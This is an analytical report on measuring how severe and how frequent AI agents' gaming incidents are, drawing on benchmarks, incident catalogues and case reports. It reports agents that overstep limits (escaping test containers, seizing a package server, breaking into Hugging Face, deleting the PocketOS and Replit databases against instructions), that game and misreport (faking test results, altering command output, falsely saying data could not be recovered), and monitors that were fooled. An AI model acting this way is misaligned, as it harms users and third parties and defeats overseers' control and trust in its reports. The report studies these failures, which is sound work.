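The Princeton study's severity score can mislead even when the judge grades every event correctly, because the weights discard the size of the loss. The judge gives each error a score from 0 to 10, which the team then converts to a weight. Scores from 1.5 to 5.5 get a weight of 0.25. Scores of 8.5 and above, which the judge's instructions reserve for critical events such as data loss or a compromised system, all get a weight of 1, whether the agent lost one booking or the whole database.

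The three levels also can't distinguish a light tail from a heavy one. Suppose losses under 10 hours count as low, 10 to 100 hours as medium, and more than 100 hours as high. The earlier lognormal and Pareto distributions, which both had an average loss of 3 hours, then have average weights of 0.266 and 0.258. Because every loss above 100 hours gets the same weight, the Pareto looks slightly safer, even though it makes a loss above 10,000 hours about 3,900 times more likely.

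A 0-to-100 scale has more room but the same defect if scores rise in proportion to the loss. If one point stands for one hour and every loss above 100 hours scores 100, the severe events of the agent with three sizes account for 0.9% of its average score instead of 90%. A logarithmic scale would work better. If every 20 points stood for a tenfold increase in the loss, the scale would cover losses from 1 hour to 100,000 hours, and analysts could convert scores back into hours before averaging. But a judge who was wrong by 20 points on one severe event would be wrong by a factor of ten in hours, and that event might dominate the average.

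Measuring the loss itself would be simpler where the test allows it. The airline benchmark already keeps a database of bookings and refunds and compares its final state with the correct one. For a wrong refund, the difference is an amount of money. Someone would still have to judge the harm in harder cases, such as the exposure of another customer's details.

### Longer tasks

The experiments that grade severity use short tasks. The Princeton team stopped agents after five minutes on an airline task and ten minutes on a GAIA question. Damage that doubles every 12 hours would grow by about half a percent in five minutes, so these tests are too short to measure how severity increases while damage goes unnoticed, or whether an agent becomes more or less likely to take shortcuts after a day of work.

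*SpecBench* varies the size of the task. Its gap is an agent's pass rate on the tests it can see minus its pass rate on hidden tests of the same program, so a gap of 100 points means the agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The worst gap was 100 points on the largest programs and 21 on the smallest.

The 90th percentile also rose, and it depends less than the maximum on how many tasks each group contains. Larger programs therefore probably leave more room for work to look finished when it isn't.

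The harm a gap causes depends on how people use the program. A gap of 100 points in a program that an engineer tests the next morning wastes a day of the agent's work and perhaps an hour of the engineer's, but a gap of 5 points in payment software could do far more harm if the failing part decides who gets paid. The gap measures the difference between apparent and actual success, so it is closer to the deception column than to the loss column in the earlier comparison of four incidents.

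The gap is also capped at 100 points, which the largest programs have already reached, so the worst gap can't rise on programs ten times as large, even if the consequences get worse.

### Events that cluster in a few runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs in July 2026. All 19 occurred in 10 runs (8.2%). If actions occurred independently at the same average rate of 0.156 per run, a Poisson model would predict at least one action in 14.4% of runs, or about 18 runs.

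Estimating from the 8.2% would therefore give only 0.086 unsanctioned actions per run, a little over half the true average. After taking one unsanctioned action, an agent seems more likely to take another in the same run, perhaps because the same obstacle remains or because the first action makes the second possible.

If each affected run had a single shortcut with several consequences, the 19 actions are only 10 events, and each event is more severe than any one of its actions suggests.

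Behaviours cluster less strongly in the Cornell runs. Affected runs averaged 2.04 behaviours, which gives an average of 1.32 over all 1,920 runs. Independent events at that rate would affect 73% of runs, compared with the observed 65%. Part of the difference must come from the mixture of errors, since some errors led to several behaviours in most runs and others to almost none. The comparison is rough because the study records the kinds of behaviour in a run, so five emails to strangers count once.

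Jha and colleagues call the runs with several behaviours spirals. In one, an agent switched off a security check after a download failed it. It then hit a limit on requests, disguised itself as an ordinary web browser, kept trying, and finally emailed the site's owner. Each step responded to the failure of the one before. Clustering alone doesn't change expected harm, but later events in a spiral may well be worse than the first, because the agent has already used up the harmless options.

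### How many events an experiment needs

Experiments of this size are good at measuring common events. They can show that agents misuse administrator rights more often when a file is protected than when a page is incomplete, that one harness leads to more false claims than another, and that agents leave about half of these behaviours out of their reports. Comparing models under identical conditions is also much fairer than comparing incident reports from different companies. But the results age quickly, and neither study covers GPT-6 Astra or other models released after May 2026.

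An experiment can measure rare severe events only if it records many events. Suppose one gaming event in 1,000 is severe, as for the agent with three sizes. An experiment that records eight events, like the test of GPT-5.5 on airline tasks, has a 0.8% chance of including a severe one. With the institute's 19 actions, the chance is 1.9%. The Cornell study, with roughly 2,500 behaviours, would have a 92% chance, but it would most likely include only two or three severe cases, too few to estimate how often they happen, let alone how much harm they do. If one event in 100,000 were severe, even the Cornell study would have only a 2.5% chance of including one.

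More runs would help, and short ones are cheap. The whole Cornell study cost about $1,200, so ten times as many runs would cost about $12,000. Long runs cost more, because an agent that works for days uses far more computing time and somebody has to read what it did.

A larger sample still can't contain a loss that the test environment makes impossible. The Cornell agents worked in isolated containers with a handful of text files and scripts, and their email tool only simulated sending messages, so they had no company database to delete or payment system to corrupt. The worst possible loss in such a test is far smaller than in a real company, so even a million runs without a disaster would be weak evidence of how bad a disaster could be. An agent can do severe harm in a test only if the test contains something valuable, such as a realistic copy of a company's systems, or if the agent can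 reach outside it. The agent in the run that ended with campus security could reach outside because it could still search the public internet.

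## Catalogues of real incidents

Agents deployed in companies can reach real databases, payment systems and customers, so records of actual incidents could contain the severe losses that a test environment rules out. Several groups now collect such records. Their lists include large losses but omit most gaming events, and an event's severity affects whether it is listed.

### What METR's scores describe

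In June 2026 METR's catalogue held 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples for the overreach and deception scores. Overreach includes breaking out of an isolated test environment, bypassing safeguards and using resources that the agent wasn't meant to have. Deception includes lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing a method because it is less likely to be detected.

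Each score has four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model is probably rating its own conduct in those cases.

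Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But successful cover-ups are the incidents least likely to reach a catalogue. Even if the 44 were a random sample, finding no such cases would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7%, by the 3/n rule of thumb.

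METR also tested Anthropic's monitors. One of its researchers worked inside the company for some weeks, acting in place of an AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR therefore thinks that current models, which have to reason in writing, would find it very hard to do the same.

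The 44 incidents come from three sources:

- METR's own tests supplied 18. These are the ones that its staff found most interesting, in a quick review, among more than 100 solutions that cheated.
- Public documents supplied 24, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies supplied two anonymously.

Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's publications. This probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models compare with others.

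METR calls its two scores measures of severity, but they grade the agent's conduct, not the damage it causes. An agent that finds an ingenious way out of a test environment gets a high overreach score even if it damages nothing. Deleting a company's only database would score low within its tier, because it takes one ordinary command that anyone with the password could type. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and for that purpose the agent's skill and stealth matter more than the damage.

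The deception score gives some indirect evidence about loss, because events that are harder to discover tend to go undetected for longer. If METR also recorded how long each incident went unnoticed, researchers could check whether high deception scores go with large losses.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, also grades behaviour. It uses five warning levels for loss of control, based on signs such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and places a group of recent incidents at Level 2.

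### Counts from databases, posts and vendors

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms involving AI, built mostly from news reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 and classes seven as failures of agents or automated workflows. In five of the seven, an agent deleted data or interrupted a service. In the other two, one agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code, and another completed a programming exercise meant for a newcomer. Each incident counts as one entry, although the losses range from a newcomer's chance to learn to a company's production database.

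The archive also mixes gaming with misuse. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page includes a spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-linked group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Atherton does separate adversarial use from ordinary workflow failures, and warns that the entries are always a fraction of the incidents that occur.

A much larger count comes from social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and related behaviour. They searched posts on X that contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation with an AI system. Their search terms found 3,391,950 posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which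 left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored these from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

In a check on 52 posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other. The scores fall away quickly:

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

The score mainly measures how strong and credible the evidence is, even though this looks like the tail of a severity distribution. A post that describes a wiped server without a screenshot scores 2, however much the server was worth. The seriousness of the incident affects only the higher scores.

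The same model gave each post a separate score for harm, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe harm mostly in words. Most of it was limited in scope, low in severity or easy to reverse. In one of the few exceptions, a stranger persuaded an agent to hand over about $270,000 in crypto tokens. They found it hard to show that scheming caused the worst losses, since a misunderstood instruction could explain them equally well. They usually give no loss figure for their clearest examples of gaming, such as an agent that invented the results of a trading test. The most severe incidents may therefore be mostly mistakes.

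Two of the catalogued examples involved a delay before detection. One agent pretended for seven hours to be a more capable model that it had failed to start. The chatbot Grok told a user for months that a human team was reviewing the user's suggestions, although no such process existed.

Two further counts come from companies that sell products to businesses using AI. One is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for Cyera, a data-security vendor. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system did damage without any attacker.

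The report lists 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218 rather than 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the report doesn't explain the difference. The text divides the 137 into 65 deletions, 30 disruptions, 23 cases of hidden damage and 19 financial losses, while the chart gives 69, 30, 29 and 10. The cases of hidden damage, which include invented records and fake test passes, are the closest to gaming, and there are 23 of them in the text but 29 in the chart.

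The few published losses also do not look independent. An earlier version of Halamish and Tokarev's report describes three incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill, each for $47,000. That could be coincidence, but the same incident may have been recorded more than once.

The other vendor, StackGen, sells a platform for running software systems. Channel Dive, a trade news site, reports that StackGen analysed almost 180,000 public records and found that AI accounted for one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents. StackGen documented at least nine cases since last year in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. Dividing nine by the number of records would not give a meaningful rate, because the records are a collection of things that went wrong, most of them without any agent.

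### Why the counts can't be added

Some cases appear in more than one list. At least four of Atherton's seven entries also appear in *Scheming in the wild*, and Halamish and Tokarev took some of their data from the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD.

The lists can also disagree about the size of a loss. For the PocketOS deletion, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Halamish and Tokarev's earlier version gives a recovery time of more than two days and describes some data as permanently lost. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the hosting provider has since recovered the data. A catalogue that copies the first reports and never updates them will tend to overstate losses that are later recovered.

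The overlap between the two lists suggests a total of about 1,050 incidents, but the true total is probably far higher. Excluding PocketOS, which happened after the X study ended, Atherton has six entries, and at least four of them are also in the study. If the study's 698 cases are therefore about two thirds of all incidents, the total is about 1,050. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. The method assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto each list, but well-known incidents are more likely to get onto both.

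### How reporting changes the tail

Someone who loses a production database has good reason to post about it, and journalists have good reason to cover it, but a skipped test that wastes an hour seldom gets a mention. Suppose the chance that an event reaches a catalogue grows as x^b, where x is the loss. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, their density is proportional to x^(−α−1). Multiplying by x^b gives a density in the catalogue proportional to x^(−(α−b)−1). Catalogued losses therefore follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α − b, which has a heavier tail than the distribution of all losses.

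Take a million gaming events with a minimum loss of 1 hour and α = 1.5. Let the chance of reporting rise with the square root of the loss, from 1% at 1 hour to 10% at 100 hours and 100% at 10,000 hours and above. On average, the numbers are:

| Loss, hours | Events that happen | Events in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 968,000 | 13,500 |
| 10 to 100 | 30,600 | 1,350 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 968 | 135 |
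| 1,000 to 10,000 | 31 | 14 |
| Over 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

Each band actually has about 32 times fewer events than the next smaller band. In the catalogue, each band up to 10,000 hours has only ten times fewer, which is the pattern for α = 1. An analyst who assumed that this pattern continued would conclude that the average loss is infinite, when it is 3 hours. Above 10,000 hours the catalogue is complete and has the correct tail index, but only about one event in a million is that large, so there are too few to estimate the index from.

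The average loss in the catalogue is about 11 hours, nearly four times the true average. Events that lose more than 1,000 hours make up 38% of the harm in the catalogue but only 3% of all harm. The catalogue also records only about 168,000 of the 3 million hours lost, so adding up its entries would understate total harm by a factor of about 18.

Hidden events bias the tail in the opposite direction, making it look less severe. In the growth model's seven-day run with an average detection delay of 24 hours, about one event in 1,100 stays hidden all week. If those events never reached a catalogue, its average severity would fall from 51 times the initial loss to 36, because the missing events are the most severe.

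Which bias is stronger probably depends on the kind of shortcut. People tend to notice when data is deleted, so catalogues are likely to exaggerate the tail for deletions. Invented results may never be discovered, so catalogues may miss the severe cases altogether. Halamish and Tokarev count 65 deletions and 23 cases of hidden damage in the text of their report. If deletions were three times as likely as hidden damage to become public, hidden damage would in fact be more common than deletions.

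Halamish and Tokarev, drawing on talks with customers, suggest that some firms never notice leaked secrets, and that others may not disclose a leak if they contained it quickly or believe it did little damage to their operations or reputation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that professional developers often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality, and that X attracts people who work in technology. A false figure in a hospital's or a ministry's records would be much less likely to be reported on X than a broken program.

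### Rates and their denominators

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their data and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed their first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But companies released several new agents and coding models during those months, and if people used agents five times as much by the end, the event rate λ would not have risen. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to firms giving agents more freedom to act unattended. More hours of use and more press interest would produce the same rise.

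Surveys typically report the share of organisations that have had an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. If incidents followed a Poisson distribution with the same rate everywhere, this would mean 0.63 incidents per organisation per year. The true average is probably higher, since organisations differ and some have many incidents. The hourly rate also depends on how much the agents worked, which the 47% figure does not show. At 0.63 incidents a year, an organisation would have about one incident per 1,600 agent-hours if its agents worked 1,000 hours a year, and one per 1.6 million if they worked a million.

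The incidents in the survey also differ from gaming events. A security incident can involve an outside attacker, while a skipped test or an invented table would seldom count as one. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* describes a wider survey by the security company Check Point, which included phishing with AI-written text and employees using AI without permission. Of the respondents, 54% reported an event and 24% couldn't tell because they lacked visibility. The true share could therefore be from 54% to 78%, even if every other answer was correct.

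The Cloud Security Alliance also found that detecting and responding to agent incidents takes hours or even days. In the growth model with damage doubling every 12 hours, response times in this range can produce anything from a mild tail to one with an infinite mean. Specialists can also have trouble detecting incidents quickly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents went beyond their instructions in some runs, even when they could have completed the task as intended. The institute had no purpose-built monitoring to follow those tests in real time.

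### What a useful record contains

Better records would help with some of these problems. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing databases can't explain why agents cause harm, because they rely on voluntary, public information. Such records usually omit sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues recommend what reports should include and what developers and the companies using agents should keep for investigators who ask. They identify three kinds of information:

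- activity logs, which can include the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its browsing history
- documentation of the system, and access to the system itself
- information about the tools that the agent used

These help investigators test three kinds of cause. System factors include training, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a broken tool and misleading information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

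One of their examples shows why all three kinds of information matter for identifying gaming. A customer-support agent normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when the order system limits the number of requests. Information about the tool would show the limit, and the developer's instructions would show what the agent should have done about it. The conversation log would show whether the agent told the customer that it hadn't seen the orders. If it didn't, the advice only looked personal, and the event is a candidate for gaming.

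An agent's written reasoning calls for more caution than a record of its actions. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that penalising models in training for reasoning about reward hacking can lead them to hide bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise put more trust in incidents where the evidence is the agent's actions.

Estimating where an event falls in the severity distribution requires its cause, the loss in money or hours, the date of that loss estimate, the detection delay, and a list of what the agent could have reached. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, another vendor's catalogue, covers part of this. For each incident, it codes what the agent could access, whether a safeguard held, and whether a real party suffered consequences. It separates harm that occurred from harm that a researcher only showed to be possible. But it records harm only as yes or no, so an hour's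 repair and the loss of a whole business would get the same entry.

Even detailed incident reports can't show exposure, because it includes every hour in which nothing went wrong. The companies that develop and run agents have the logs of those hours.

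## Case reports of severe events

A detailed case report keeps the order of events over days of activity, which a catalogue entry reduces to a line or two. Readers can therefore see where a small obstacle led to a large loss and which circumstance was decisive. Like catalogues, case reports can't show how often such losses happen.

### Hugging Face: a test with impossible tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a given flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. Some tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

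The agents ran in separate containers without direct internet access, but they all installed software from a shared package server. Agents in training had begun misusing this server two months earlier, also because of tasks they couldn't complete:

| Date, 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | One fails to break into the server but finds that it can write files there; another leaves a note asking for a missing file | |
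| 26 May | Reach the internet through the server | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June – 4 July | Take administrator control of the server and overload it | On-call staff investigate an alert on 27 June and see no need to stop the test |
| 5–7 July | | OpenAI takes the server offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8–10 July | Reach the internet again, start a new message board and share 14 Hugging Face access tokens that they found online | |
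| 11–13 July | Run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 19–20 July | Take control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigates a new alert and links its agents to Hugging Face |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July message board at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, a check that OpenAI had not set up. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could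 get round this check.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face could rebuild machines and replace passwords, but it couldn't take back the code and data that the agents had copied. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark. The harm could have been much greater if the agents had altered a popular model, because this could have affected everyone who downloaded it.

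Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about two days after the first command ran on its servers. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack.

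The severity of an event depends on the time until someone stops the agent, which can be much longer than the time until someone notices the event. OpenAI's staff saw the June misuse within a day of the takeover, but the server stayed online for another eight days. A similar delay may have occurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

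### Was it gaming, and what did it cost?

The agents were trying to game a test, but a gaming event by definition also requires the appearance of success. Wijk and colleagues had found no general method of fooling the scorer by 13 July. The intrusion counts as a gaming event only if at least one agent received credit for a flag that it had copied. Otherwise it was a failed attempt that caused serious damage, and a strict count would omit it. A company that records only successful gaming could therefore miss its most damaging incident.

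OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer. This doesn't show that the event rate rises during a run, because even at a constant rate, a longer run is more likely to include at least one event. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and harness of its commercial coding product, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell to under 1% of the original level.

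The best public figure for the loss covers only OpenAI's investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigation used 3 million hours of processor time. Industry experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million a reasonable guess. OpenAI may have taken the computing time from its research budget instead of buying more, in which case the loss includes whatever research it gave up.

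The estimate leaves out the cost of Hugging Face's repairs and any damages from lawsuits. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes a request for $100 million worth of computing, which is a demand, not a measurement of the damage.

Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) reports a lawyer's view that no known case of an out-of-control agent had led to a confirmed breach of regulated third-party data. But The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* describes a Florida lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images online and hacked an Australian government website containing health information. If the courts confirm these claims, they would count as separate incidents, with harm that cannot be reversed.

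### One event or 17,600

The 700 attackers count as one event under the counting rule because they shared a method. The whole affair might still count as three events, because OpenAI noticed the June takeover before the July attack and says the attack on its own systems didn't contribute to the one on Hugging Face.

The table shows how the choice affects the results, assuming a total loss of $7 million, 30,000 runs (Wijk and colleagues say only "tens of thousands") and a constant event rate. The last column uses the penalty California is seeking. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state sued on 16 November 2026 and wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves.

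| What counts as one event | Events | Average loss | Chance of an event in 3,000 more runs | Penalty at $5,000 per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole affair | 1 | $7 million | 9.5% | $5,000 |
| Each separate breach | 3 | $2.3 million | 26% | $15,000 |
| Each attacking agent | 700 | $10,000 | nearly 100% | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $400 | nearly 100% | $88 million |

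The expected harm of 3,000 more runs is $700,000 in every row, but the forecast depends on what counts as an event. An analyst who counts each agent separately would expect about 70 attackers, while one who counts the whole attack as a single event would expect probably none, with a small chance of another attack by hundreds of agents. The second forecast fits the evidence better. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack quickly joined in, so their decisions were far from independent.

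The count also determines whether the losses appear to have a heavy tail. Suppose OpenAI's records contained 100 other gaming events, each costing $10,000. If the Hugging Face affair counts as one event, it accounts for 88% of the total loss of $8 million. If it counts as 700 events of $10,000 each, the worst of the 800 events accounts for about 0.1%.

When each violation carries a fine, even total harm depends on how many violations are counted. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public. If each incident counted as one violation with a $5,000 fine, the total would be at least $400,000 instead of $135,000. The alleged incidents aren't all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations or decided what counts as one violation.

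### PocketOS: one deletion, several estimates

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* reports that the agent found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The token had no restrictions, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Within nine seconds, that single call deleted the live database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same storage volume.

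This was probably an error rather than gaming. In the explanation that ITPro quotes, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the test environment. An explanation written after the event is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. But the deletion also didn't make the agent look successful, because rental companies lost access to recent bookings. Either way, the agent overreached by using a token from elsewhere in the system.

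Early reports described a partial backup with significant gaps, but Railway later recovered the missing data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rental companies lost 300 hours of work during the outage and would have needed another 5,000 to rebuild the data by hand. The recovery would then have cut the estimated harm from 5,300 hours to 300, a factor of about 18, even though the agent's action was the same.

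The loss also depended on which of Railway's systems received the command. Users had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API, so the same mistake might now take only a few minutes to undo.

### Replit: a false claim about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Although he had told it to make no more changes without permission, the agent ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It admitted the deletion but told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it.

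Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts.

The deletion broke an explicit instruction, but it wasn't gaming because it didn't make the work look finished. Lemkin also reported that the agent had filled a database with invented people and misreported test results. Both are closer to gaming because they made the application look as if it worked.

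The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered could have done more harm than the deletion itself. If rebuilding each of about 2,400 records took 15 minutes, a user who believed the agent would have spent 600 hours rebuilding data that could have been restored. That figure is the same whether the agent was concealing something or was simply wrong. An agent's own account is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to attempt a recovery after it deletes data.

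### Two cases with weaker evidence

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that in September 2026 a developer accused Claude Code of deleting 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The story rests on a single Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. Even if the count is right, it doesn't measure the loss, because software projects often contain tens of thousands of files that can easily be downloaded again, while one file of original work with no backup could take a week to replace. Without knowing what the files were, what the agent was trying to do and whether the developer had a backup, nobody can classify the event as gaming or error, or estimate the loss.

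The other case concerns the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a claim from sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season. The programme director said the backup had failed, so the editors had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned it, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

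The two explanations may describe the same event, if a person gave an agent more access than it needed. But an incident catalogue would include the loss of months of work if it followed Aftonbladet and omit the case if it followed TV4. The accounts agree about the loss but not the cause, the reverse of the PocketOS case. Without knowing the agent's task, it is impossible to tell whether any gaming occurred.

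### Access and undo

Each of these losses depended heavily on something other than the agent's action:

| Case | What kept the loss from being larger | What would have made it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The agents left public models and datasets unaltered | Stopping the tests after the June alert |
| PocketOS | Railway recovered the data | A 48-hour undo period for every deletion |
| Replit | Lemkin tried a restore despite the agent's claim | A separate test database |
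| Television edit | The raw footage survived | A working backup |

When an agent deletes data, having a working backup can matter more than how much the agent deletes, but only if the agent can't reach the backup. At PocketOS, the agent could reach it.

An undo period works only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. If the chance of discovery is the same every hour and the average delay is 6 hours, only about 1 deletion in 3,000 goes unnoticed for more than 48 hours. The share rises to 14% with an average delay of 24 hours and 51% with 72 hours. People notice a missing production database at once, so a 48-hour undo period removes most of the loss. The same period protects much less against an agent that deletes 3,000 awkward records and reports a successful migration, because nobody has a reason to look for them.

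An undo feature cannot reverse copying, so limiting what the agent can access is the only protection against incidents like the copying of Hugging Face's private source code.

However, an agent's reach is hard to measure, because a list of its official permissions can be badly incomplete. The agents in OpenAI's tests were officially limited to their own containers, the target software and a package server, but they could also reach anything that an unknown flaw in the server or a password on the public internet would open. PocketOS's agent needed no unknown flaw, because it could already read the token. A more realistic estimate of the severity cap would include every credential the agent can find and everything those credentials unlock.

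### False reports

An invented result causes harm only when someone acts on it, so the same false table can cause no harm or a great deal, depending on who reads it.

In the earlier example, an agent tests three settings and invents results for two more. If all five settings were equally likely to be the best, there is a 40% chance that the best one was untested. If the invented results look mediocre, a user who trusts the table will choose the best of the three tested settings. If the better setting would have cut a $50,000 computing bill by 1%, the mistake costs $500. If the user decides against the whole project, it costs nothing. If a manufacturer uses the table to set a safety limit, someone could be hurt.

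Some documented cases have had consequences, although none clearly involves an autonomous agent gaming its task. ITPro describes an incident at Meta in early 2026, in which an engineer followed an agent's advice and exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised employees. The advice was bad, but it wasn't necessarily an attempt to look successful. ITPro attributes the incident to human error, as TV4 did with its lost season. Harm from false reports is probably often attributed this way, since a person always takes the final step.

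In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that cited nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm had used a language model in preparing the report. This was a person's use of a tool and not an autonomous run, but it shows how a monetary cost gets attached to a false report. The refund reflects what the government paid for the work, not the cost of any decision that relied on it, so it would have been the same whether nobody read the report or a minister based a policy on the invented sources.

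The Hugging Face case also included false records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they examined had altered the recorded output of some commands. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The alterations they found were small trials, but they couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

The harm from a faked test result depends on whether it shows a success or a failure. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A faked success would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which might lead to unnecessary restrictions or a delayed release. A faked failure takes about the same effort but could do far more harm, because OpenAI might release a dangerous model with too little protection.

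Many losses from false reports will never be recorded. To count one, somebody has to discover that the result is false, find the decisions that relied on it, and work out what people would have decided with the correct result. If each of these happened half the time, independently of the others, records would include only one such loss in eight. Decisions that cause large losses may be more likely to prompt an investigation, but they also tend to draw on many sources, which makes the effect of a single false figure harder to isolate. Companies could make the affected decisions easier to find by recording which documents use an agent's results.

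## Loss records from banking and computer security, and how a tail is estimated

Case reports show how large a loss was, but not how often losses of that size happen or how much larger the next one could be. Estimating either requires a long list of losses measured in the same unit. Banks have such lists for fraud, errors and system failures, and privacy campaigners have one for exposed personal data. Statisticians have used these lists to estimate how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows.

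### Estimating the tail index

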